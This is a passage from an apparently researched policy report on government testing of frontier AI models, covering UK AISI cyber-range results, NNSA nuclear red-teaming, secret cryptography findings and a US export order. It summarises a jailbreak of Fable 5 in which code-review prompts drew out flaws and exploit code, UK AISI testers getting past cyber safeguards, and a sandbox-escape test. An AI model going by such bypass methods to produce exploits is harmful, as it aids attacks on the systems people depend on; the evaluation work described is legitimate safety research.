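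To test that, the institute had built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The attack on this network has 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

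Those three successes show that the model could carry out the whole attack unaided, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. If the attempts were independent, a 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from about 7% to 65%. GPT-5.5 later completed the same attack in one of ten attempts, but the difference is too small to prove that it was less capable of the attack.

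The AI Security Institute also did some of an attacker's work for the model by giving it access to the network and telling it to attack. The simulated network had no staff defending it and lacked security software that companies often use. The model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had access, but could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

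In April, the model also failed at Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. This was weak evidence that factories or power stations were safe, because the model got stuck in the office-style part of the network before it reached the industrial equipment. In May, the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. A government relying on the April result would therefore have had outdated information within weeks.

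UK AISI then turned to defended systems. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the institute was building harder tests with active defences. By June it had a 23-step simulation called Doing Life, with antivirus software on every machine, older protocols switched off and network traffic signed to prevent tampering. No model had finished it, though Mythos 5 and at least one other had reached step 21. Basic protections thus made a full takeover harder but did not stop models from getting most of the way. The system recorded the intrusions but nobody responded to them, so the simulation did not show how models would perform against alert defenders.

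Britain gained practical knowledge from its early access. The Decoder reported in April that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government had already acted on the findings, but the report did not describe the action. The institute's public advice was fairly ordinary. It recommended installing security updates, controlling who has access, configuring systems securely and keeping thorough logs. Organisations could follow this advice without access to Mythos, and other governments received it on the same day as British companies.

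### What the reports leave out

A system card that names a tester is good evidence that the test took place, but a card that doesn't mention a government is only weak evidence that the government did not test the model. Britain tested Mythos Preview, for example, but the model's card did not name its government testers. The card for Mythos 5 has no section on CAISI, which doesn't settle whether CAISI tested the model, and the company may have left a government out at that government's request. Britain's record may look stronger than America's partly because UK AISI publishes more.

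The cards also rarely state how long a government had the model. For Mythos 5.1, METR reported ten business days of access, during which it could read the model's reasoning. It also received scores on 212 benchmarks and interviewed an Anthropic employee. Only brief statements by officials describe the access that ENISA and CERT-In had. UK AISI described its findings on Fable 5's safeguards as interim results from "a compressed testing window", and it was still testing when Anthropic released the model. An unnamed partner that tested Mythos Preview's skill at AI research was also severely short of time, which limited how many experiments the model could run.

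Testing "before release" also doesn't guarantee that a government tested the model that customers later received. Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. UK AISI tested the cyber skills of early checkpoints of Mythos 5, but it tested the final version of Fable 5's safeguards. The April and May results for Mythos Preview suggest that differences between checkpoints can matter. Mythos 5 did not complete Cooling Tower, although the newer checkpoint of its predecessor, Mythos Preview, had.

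Even published scores can be hard to compare. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 reports that the model scored 66.7% on single attempts at UK AISI's expert-level challenges, with a margin of error of 15.9 points, and ranks it second among the models the institute had tested. A week later, according to Digital Today, the institute published an average of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 on its hardest challenges, ahead of 68.6% for Mythos Preview. But its April report had given Mythos Preview 73% on expert-level tasks. The institute may have used different challenges or settings. The differences are small enough that the order of the two models could be due to chance.

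Many tests never lead to a public report on a particular model. UK AISI began testing in November 2023 and published its first public analysis of the trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) describes the report as bringing together two years of work. The American column would probably contain more tests if all of CAISI's evaluations were public. Some results appear only in a developer's card. The unnamed partner that tested Mythos Preview's cyber skills found that the model could not devise a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. If that partner was UK AISI, the institute left this relatively reassuring result out of its April report.

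Outside researchers can check how openly developers report such work, but usually not the work itself. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compared the card with earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assessed how transparent and verifiable the documents were, and did not evaluate the models.

It is also hard to tell whether a government's findings changed a release. Anthropic wrote that it had included outside testers' results in its risk assessment of Mythos Preview, but said it restricted the model because of capabilities seen in its own testing. UK AISI found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards within a few hours, at least for single questions. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it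 to complete a long task. Anthropic released Fable 5 while this work continued and said it planned to keep improving the safeguards. It did not say whether the British findings had led to any change before launch.

OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release to strengthen its protections. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* links the delay to the company's assessment that the model might reach a "critical" level of cyber capability, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. UK AISI tested Astra before its public release, but the British government did not say in its statement whether that test influenced the delay.

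## What is known about classified testing in the United States

The US government also examines AI models in secret, so published reports understate its access. Anthropic has described one such programme, on nuclear weapons, in some detail. Most of the other evidence comes from short official announcements and unnamed people who spoke to journalists. The evidence suggests that US agencies examine models in more depth than other governments are known to, though not always earlier. The nuclear testers worked on models that the public could already use. In the cryptography case of December 2026, by contrast, US agencies seem to have known about the findings months before the public did.

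### Why some tests need secrets

Only someone who already knows how to build a nuclear weapon can tell whether a model's explanation of how to build one is right. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about weapon design is classified from the moment anyone produces it, so a correct answer from a model could be classified. An AI company can do little about this alone. Training its model to refuse every question that mentions uranium would also block legitimate questions from students and reactor engineers.

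In biology, scientific journals contain more of the relevant knowledge, and outside experts can judge many of a model's answers. Secret information still matters for some questions, such as which germs a country's sensors would miss, just as an agency's undisclosed exploits matter in cyber tests.

Test results can be dangerous too. Suppose a model gives ten instructions for making a weapon and three are wrong. Someone who doesn't know which ones are wrong will probably fail, but a test report that marked the errors would show them which instructions to fix.

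### The nuclear tests of Claude

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024. It started with Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). NNSA experts red-teamed the model, attacking it to find its weaknesses, and looked for ways people could misuse it to develop weapons. Anthropic worked with its partner Amazon Web Services to prepare the model for government testing, Firstpost reported. Anthropic believed that no frontier model had been in a top secret environment before.

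The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and to include Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had released Claude 3 Sonnet in March 2024, a month before the tests began, and it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June. The NNSA had unusually deep access, but not early access. Britain had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch, though no published account suggests it used nuclear secrets.

In August 2025 Anthropic said that the NNSA had given it a list of warning signs in return, after testing Claude models in a secure environment for a year. The signs distinguish conversations about building nuclear weapons from those about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a level of classification that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it, and they used it to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones.

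The NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so Anthropic generated artificial prompts to test the classifier (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

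The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Since its only errors were missed weapons queries, about 73% of the prompts were weapons queries (3.8% of all prompts, divided by the 5.2% of weapons queries missed). That leaves around 80 harmless prompts out of about 300. With no false alarms in 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4%, which would be a serious nuisance in real use, where weapons queries are rare.

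When Anthropic applied the classifier to part of Claude's real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations that only discussed news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged test queries from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

Anthropic's published account includes these scores but not whether Claude ever gave the NNSA's testers useful help with a weapon, which is the result another government would most want. Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. It did not mention sharing the list of warning signs with foreign governments. Those governments benefit if the classifier catches someone in their country trying to build a weapon, but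 they have to trust an American agency's choice of signs.

### TRAINS and CAISI's classified work

The nuclear partnership involved one company and a few government laboratories. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, created a group to coordinate such work across the government: the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members:

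- the Defense Department, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the National Security Agency (NSA)
- the Energy Department, along with ten national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security and its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency
- the National Institutes of Health

By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part. The members develop new tests, assess risks together and carry out joint red-teaming. Their work includes nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

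CAISI chairs TRAINS and has agreements with developers, but other agencies have the classified information and specialists. Through TRAINS, an expert on chemical weapons could help test a model without the expert's agency negotiating its own agreement with the developer.

All the group's listed members are American. The announcement came just before the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The US government was setting up a forum for testing with its allies and, at the same time, a separate national group for the most sensitive work. NIST said one of the group's purposes was to maintain American leadership in AI.

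News reports differed on how much classified testing CAISI's May 2026 agreements involve. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that CAISI would test the models in classified environments. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reported only that the agreements "support" such testing, and The Decoder reported only that they allow it. The weaker version is safer to rely on because it matches NIST's announcement. The agreements allow CAISI to test models in classified environments, but they don't show how many of its 40 or so evaluations, if any, took place in one.

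### The National Security Agency

The NSA belongs to TRAINS, and under the June 2026 executive order its director decides which models count as covered frontier models. The agency may have more influence than these formal roles suggest. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. The article also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, which VandeHei likened to a secret regulatory regime.

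These claims rest on unnamed sources, and VandeHei did not identify the models or explain what rejection involved. The June order gives the government no power to block a release, so if the report is right, officials presumably relied on persuasion or other powers, such as export controls. VandeHei also described the NSA as the only federal agency able to red-team the best models and handle an encryption crisis. The red-teaming part of that claim is doubtful given CAISI's record of evaluations, but the encryption part is plausible because the NSA is the government's centre for making and breaking codes.

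Because this kind of review is secret, other governments that receive a model late, such as those in London or Brussels, may not know whether the company was still working on its safeguards or the NSA had asked it to wait.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep its products out of military contracts. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the products, and Anthropic sued.

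The dispute was about buying and using a model. An agency that tests a model wants to find out what it can do, which doesn't require the company's permission to use it in war. The government could therefore reject Anthropic as a supplier and still want to examine its models, perhaps even more so if it distrusted the company.

Later events suggest that the dispute did not close the main channels for testing and disclosure. In April Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos Preview. In May The Decoder still counted Anthropic among five developers giving the US government models before release. By December Anthropic had reported highly sensitive findings to the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department.

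The dispute may have damaged other testing arrangements. Anthropic described its nuclear work several months before the dispute, so its account does not cover whether the NNSA kept testing Claude afterwards. Classified testing requires someone to install and maintain the model on secure government systems. If agencies removed Claude from those systems because they could no longer use it for ordinary work, testers may have lost a convenient way to access it, even though nobody had banned testing.

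### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Encryption protects messages with mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a secret key. RSA, a widely used method, depends on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a huge number. A better way of solving one of these problems weakens every system that relies on it. Governments and companies were already moving to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that use other problems and are designed to resist quantum computers.

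In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in the preceding months. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They did not name the affected algorithms, publish their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses. They said the weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public.

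VandeHei's sources said the private talks began in the summer. They said Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of them paused.

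According to Lausson (2026), in *Les progrès IA sur la cryptographie sont graves*, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research and leave the rest to the agency. The New York Times had already reported the request on 3 December. The companies may not have liked the idea, since their joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

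Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists on 3 December that the agency had learned of the discovery from its US government partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) does not say when the NCSC was told. Whitehouse confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but would not identify the algorithms and referred questions about who had found it to the NSA. UK AISI regularly tests both companies' models before release, but nothing published suggests that this testing gave Britain an earlier warning.

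Some private companies also heard before the public. Matthew Prince, the head of the American internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" and could not yet give all the details. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes him advising people to assume the problem concerned anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, another common method. Cloudflare may have known before some allied governments did.

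| When | Who learned | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| From summer 2026, according to VandeHei | NSA and CAISI | The companies' progress towards breaking encryption |
| By 3 December, exact date unknown | Britain's NCSC | Enough to confirm that the discovery was new and valid |
| By 3 December, exact date unknown | Cloudflare | Details that it could not share |
| 2 December | The public | AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography in use |
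| 5 December | The public | Anthropic and OpenAI had each found weaknesses |

It is not known when other allies learned. Germany's BSI was recommending a rapid move to quantum-safe cryptography by 3 December, according to *BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie* (2026), but the public warning alone could have prompted this. The next day ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, issued a notice that it described as a response to recent publications. Neither reaction settles whether the agency had a private briefing. Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence closely with the United States and Britain, so they may have heard through the same channels as the NCSC, but that is a guess based on the alliance's usual practice.

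### Secrecy and its costs

There is a good case for keeping the cryptographic methods secret. Maintainers can often patch a software flaw within days, but organisations would need years to replace the affected algorithms in browsers, banking systems and hardware. Attackers could use a published method throughout that time. Defenders can switch to the newer standards without knowing how an attack on the old ones works. VandeHei praised the handling of the findings as "smart, proactive thinking".

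But secrecy of this kind may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, so a third team could do the same, and it might not be American or inclined to report them. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, so any foreign ministry that kept using a weak algorithm while the findings were secret added to the material that someone may eventually decrypt. The governments that knew first had a chance to protect their most sensitive messages sooner.

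The public warnings were also hard to interpret. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The same day, the NSA and two other agencies announced that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements can be true if the danger is serious but some years away, though outsiders could not judge its severity or timing. Even cybersecurity experts struggled to interpret the warnings, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), and the price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, plunged.

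The organisations that knew more set no clear example either. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027, while the NCSC, which had received a classified briefing, kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. The companies and the NCSC may well agree about the danger and have different dates because a young technology company can replace its systems faster than a government can. A government without a briefing cannot tell whether they agree, and has to choose between spending heavily on a rushed replacement and trusting the British timetable.

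That same week, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several of the new post-quantum standards. One result was a theoretical attack. Anthropic had shared the results with the US government in advance, and a group of outside cryptographers, which had received the papers about two weeks earlier, published its own analysis. Because the papers and the analysis were public, ANSSI could assess the work within days. It largely agreed with the outside group's technical conclusions, which it summarised as showing that the attack would need more than 2^1000 quantum operations, compared with an estimated 2^256 electrons in the universe, and that existing attacks need far less computation. The agency could therefore explain to French organisations why they should continue their post-quantum migration.

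ANSSI could do nothing comparable with the secret findings. Whitehouse's confirmation that they were valid is somewhat reassuring because it comes from a second government, but he did not say whether British experts had checked the mathematics themselves or relied on the NSA. Anthropic could safely publish its attack because nobody can carry it out, so the comparison is not entirely fair to the secret approach. Still, the two-week review suggests that, as a compromise, developers or the US government could let a small group of trusted foreign cryptographers check more dangerous findings in confidence. The NNSA made a similar compromise when it wrote a list of warning signs that Anthropic's staff were allowed to read.

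The secrecy around the US testing framework is much harder to justify. The administration has declined to release key documents about how it examines models under the June order. Officials could reasonably withhold details that might help a developer or an adversary to game the tests. But the length of a review, the agency in charge and the rules on sharing models with allies reveal nothing about how to build a weapon or break a code. Without seeing the sharing rules, an allied government waiting for a model does not know whether to press the developer or Washington.

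## How the US government took control of the access list in mid-2026

For almost three weeks in June 2026, foreign governments had to ask the US government for access to Anthropic's newest models, because the Commerce Department had barred all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had previously decided who could use Mythos in consultation with officials, but according to unnamed sources, officials were making those decisions by July.

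The middle of this case is well documented because both companies published statements and journalists saw the government's letters. Accounts of the beginning and end come mostly from anonymous sources.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April | The White House reportedly opposes adding about 70 organisations to Project Glasswing | Unnamed officials |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more organisations | Anthropic's statement |
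| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's statement |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models | Anthropic's statement and a letter seen by journalists |
| By 25 June | Britain reportedly asks for an exemption and fails to get one | A news report that does not identify its source |
| 26 June | The department lets listed US organisations use Mythos 5 | Anthropic's statement and a letter seen by journalists |
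| 26 June | OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's statement |
| 30 June | The department lifts its controls on both Anthropic models | Anthropic's statement |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public | News reports |
| 17 July | Officials are reportedly choosing who gets restricted models | Two unnamed people; the White House calls participation voluntary |

### The White House objects to a longer list

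By late April, about 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic proposed adding roughly 70 more, but the White House opposed the plan, according to a Wall Street Journal story quoted in Political Wire's *White House Opposes Plan to Expand Access to Mythos* (2026). An anonymous administration official told Bloomberg the same, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. It is unclear what the White House would have done if Anthropic had gone ahead.

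Officials were reportedly worried about both security and computing power. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, and others believed that Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. A shortage could have affected the government directly, because the National Security Agency was already using the model. If that was the main concern, the White House was protecting the government's own access to the model.

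Anthropic disputed the point about computing power but did not deny the opposition. A spokesperson said "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was talking with the government about bringing in more parties, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Anthropic was therefore discussing its access list with officials weeks before any order or framework mentioned one.

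### The expansion of 2 June

Five weeks later, Anthropic announced a much bigger expansion than the one the White House had opposed. It would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. A person who spoke to the Financial Times named 14 of the countries, including Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*.

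Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. It planned to add more organisations abroad.

Anthropic wrote that the expansion followed several weeks of close collaboration with its partners, the software industry and the US government. Officials may have approved the new list, or the company may only have kept them informed. Many of the new organisations could have had little time to use the model before the government stepped in, because each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. President Trump signed his executive order on frontier models on the same day, and the Commerce Department acted ten days later.

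### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

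Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the department tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds: a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation meant to keep American technology from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Export law can also treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", so the order could apply to a foreign engineer in San Francisco.

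The law firm considered several parts of this unprecedented. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had extended controls to model weights but not to models themselves. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power. Nobody had used the military intelligence rule to require a licence for every foreigner, including citizens of allied countries.

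Congressman Sam Liccardo questioned the new use of these powers in a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order cancelled. The department lifted the controls within weeks, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful.

### Why a ban on foreigners cut off everyone

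The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Customers use its models through accounts with Anthropic or through cloud services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An account normally comes with an email address and payment details but no proof of citizenship, and a business may share one account among employees of many nationalities. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

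US agencies seem to have lost access to Mythos 5 as well, because the department later had to allow some of them to use it again. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. Taken literally, that includes Mythos Preview, so some foreign partners may have kept using the older model.

### The bypass and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in Dawn. He did not describe any evidence in the letter. Officials told Anthropic that the immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards on Fable 5.

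Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models, had found the jailbreak. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Administration officials said Anthropic had not taken Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

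Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which is routine defensive work. When Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap Anthropic model. The company argued that if the government applied this standard to everyone, no developer could release a new model.

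Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the order had a factual basis, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Tech Policy Press reported that Stamos also organised an open letter from cybersecurity leaders asking the administration to reverse the order.

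The government's concern was reasonable in principle. Anyone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have the abilities of Mythos 5, and officials could not be sure that a small gap would stay small. But a ban on foreigners was a poor remedy because an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. The jailbreak also does not explain why the department also banned Mythos 5, which only approved partners could use and which had fewer safeguards to bypass. Fear of foreign intelligence services explains the order better, though it hardly justifies including the governments of close allies.

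Testing before release did not prevent the dispute. Anthropic says that the US government, UK AISI and private firms helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities). An agency that tests a model early may therefore have little influence on what another part of the same government does after release.

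### Allies turn to Washington

The British prime minister's office asked the White House to exempt the UK and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The article does not identify who gave that answer or who told journalists about it, so the exact words are uncertain, but the first organisations to regain access were all American.

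EU officials also held talks with the White House. The Next Web lists ENISA among the bodies that lost access, although the same article describes the agency as still negotiating for it a few days earlier. Nolan (2026) reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Washington had for the first time effectively used a "kill switch" on foreign access to American AI.

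European leaders met President Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in France in mid-June. According to RUSI, they did not discuss the order. RUSI saw the meeting as an attempt by the Europeans to join a conversation between the White House and Anthropic, and that conversation produced the useful results. Trump said afterwards that he no longer saw Anthropic as a national security threat, and the White House and the company began work on a way to judge the severity of flaws in AI models.

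### The list in Annex A

On 26 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter with a list of organisations, Annex A. Anthropic could now supply Mythos 5 to these organisations and their foreign employees without a licence, and its own foreign employees could use the model again. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies.

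Access now depended on a person's employer instead of their nationality, and Anthropic could check employment much more easily. As a result, a French engineer at a listed American bank could use Mythos 5, but the cybersecurity agency of France, a US ally, could not.

Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these partners, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Fable 5 has stronger safeguards but remained unavailable to everyone. That makes some sense if the department mainly feared diversion, because officials could vet a hundred known organisations but not the general public.

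### What ended the controls

The department lifted its controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. This suggests that the government's testers did not think Fable 5 had been poorly protected before.

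Anthropic also promised chosen US government agencies earlier and fuller access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Its engineers would work alongside the government's testers, and the company would supply computing power for the testers' research. It would also show officials its reports on misuse before publishing them. The department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

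Anthropic's announcement included no such promises to other governments. Some of the promises to the US government continued older work with CAISI, and Anthropic might have offered the rest anyway. Still, the dispute began with a ban on foreign users and ended with the US government getting better early access than before. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

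Foreign members of Project Glasswing did not automatically get Mythos 5 back. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to more domestic and foreign partners. The licence requirement had ended by then, so the company was consulting officials about foreign partners without any published legal duty to do so.

### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 on request

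OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June. Instead, it gave them to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress. The company had shown officials beforehand what the models could do, and it told the officials which partners would take part, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026).

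AsiaOne reported that only about 20 customers, all approved by the Trump administration, could use the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that officials approved each name or simply received a list.

OpenAI complied but objected publicly, writing that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and "global partners who need them". The government asked for a limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol even though OpenAI judged that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks, and that it did not reach the company's "critical" level of cyber risk.

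Quartz (2026) reported that the administration then approved a broad release and that the public got GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July. The 13-day delay was shorter than Fable 5's absence and involved no export order or published legal demand. But OpenAI had good reason to cooperate, because the Commerce Department had just shut down a competitor's newest models.

### Who picks the trusted partners

On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now deciding which organisations got new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that this applied to Project Glasswing and to Daybreak, a similar programme at OpenAI. Officials were reportedly working through a programme called Gold Eagle. The companies had previously made these decisions themselves.

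The White House denied that it was requiring companies to get its approval for releases and said that participation was "voluntary". Its statement and CNBC's report could both be accurate, because a company may be free to stay out of the programme but have to accept the government's choice of partners once it joins. The June executive order already gave officials a say in choosing partners, but CNBC's sources said officials had the final say, which no published document confirms.

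Companies outside the process had trouble finding out how to get on the list. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted-partner programme as possibly one of the most sought-after in corporate America. A foreign cybersecurity agency probably knew even less than large American companies did about how to apply.

### The argument over licensing

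In May the White House cancelled a signing ceremony for the order a few hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders. According to Lawfare, one concern about the draft was that voluntary review could become a de facto licensing regime, in which companies would need permission in practice though no law required it. By 26 June a commentator at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, thought this had happened (*What Should Be Done*, 2026).

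Conner used the same description in Lawfare in October, after setting out the full argument in August for the Center for American Progress. Conner argued that the administration's steps together functioned as a licensing system, although no single step created one. The administration set the standards that models had to meet, decided who could use them early and told companies when they could release them. Conner warned that a president could secretly give one political party's organisation early access and refuse the other's. The same discretion would allow officials to favour one ally over another without explaining why.

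The export order also weakens the reassurance in Just Security that the president could not impose licensing without a statute, because Lutnick invoked an existing statute. A court might have rejected his use of it, but Anthropic had to comply that same evening, and a challenge would have taken much longer.

Conner's argument is weaker where it claims that the administration was punishing companies for not complying with its requests. No published evidence shows that Anthropic had refused to submit Fable 5 for review. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing before launch, and the framework under the executive order did not exist yet. The administration instead complained that Anthropic had responded badly to a security report. Conner also accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wanted Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with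 disclosure and court review. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe releases, provided a law sets out a fair and transparent process.

Critics of the administration objected most to the lack of rules. Saif Khan, a technology adviser under President Biden, told Politico that the approvals were "opaque" and "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. Tech Policy Press proposed that officials keep their detailed tests classified but publish a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether their models were under review. Allies could also use the threshold to work out which models they might have to wait for.

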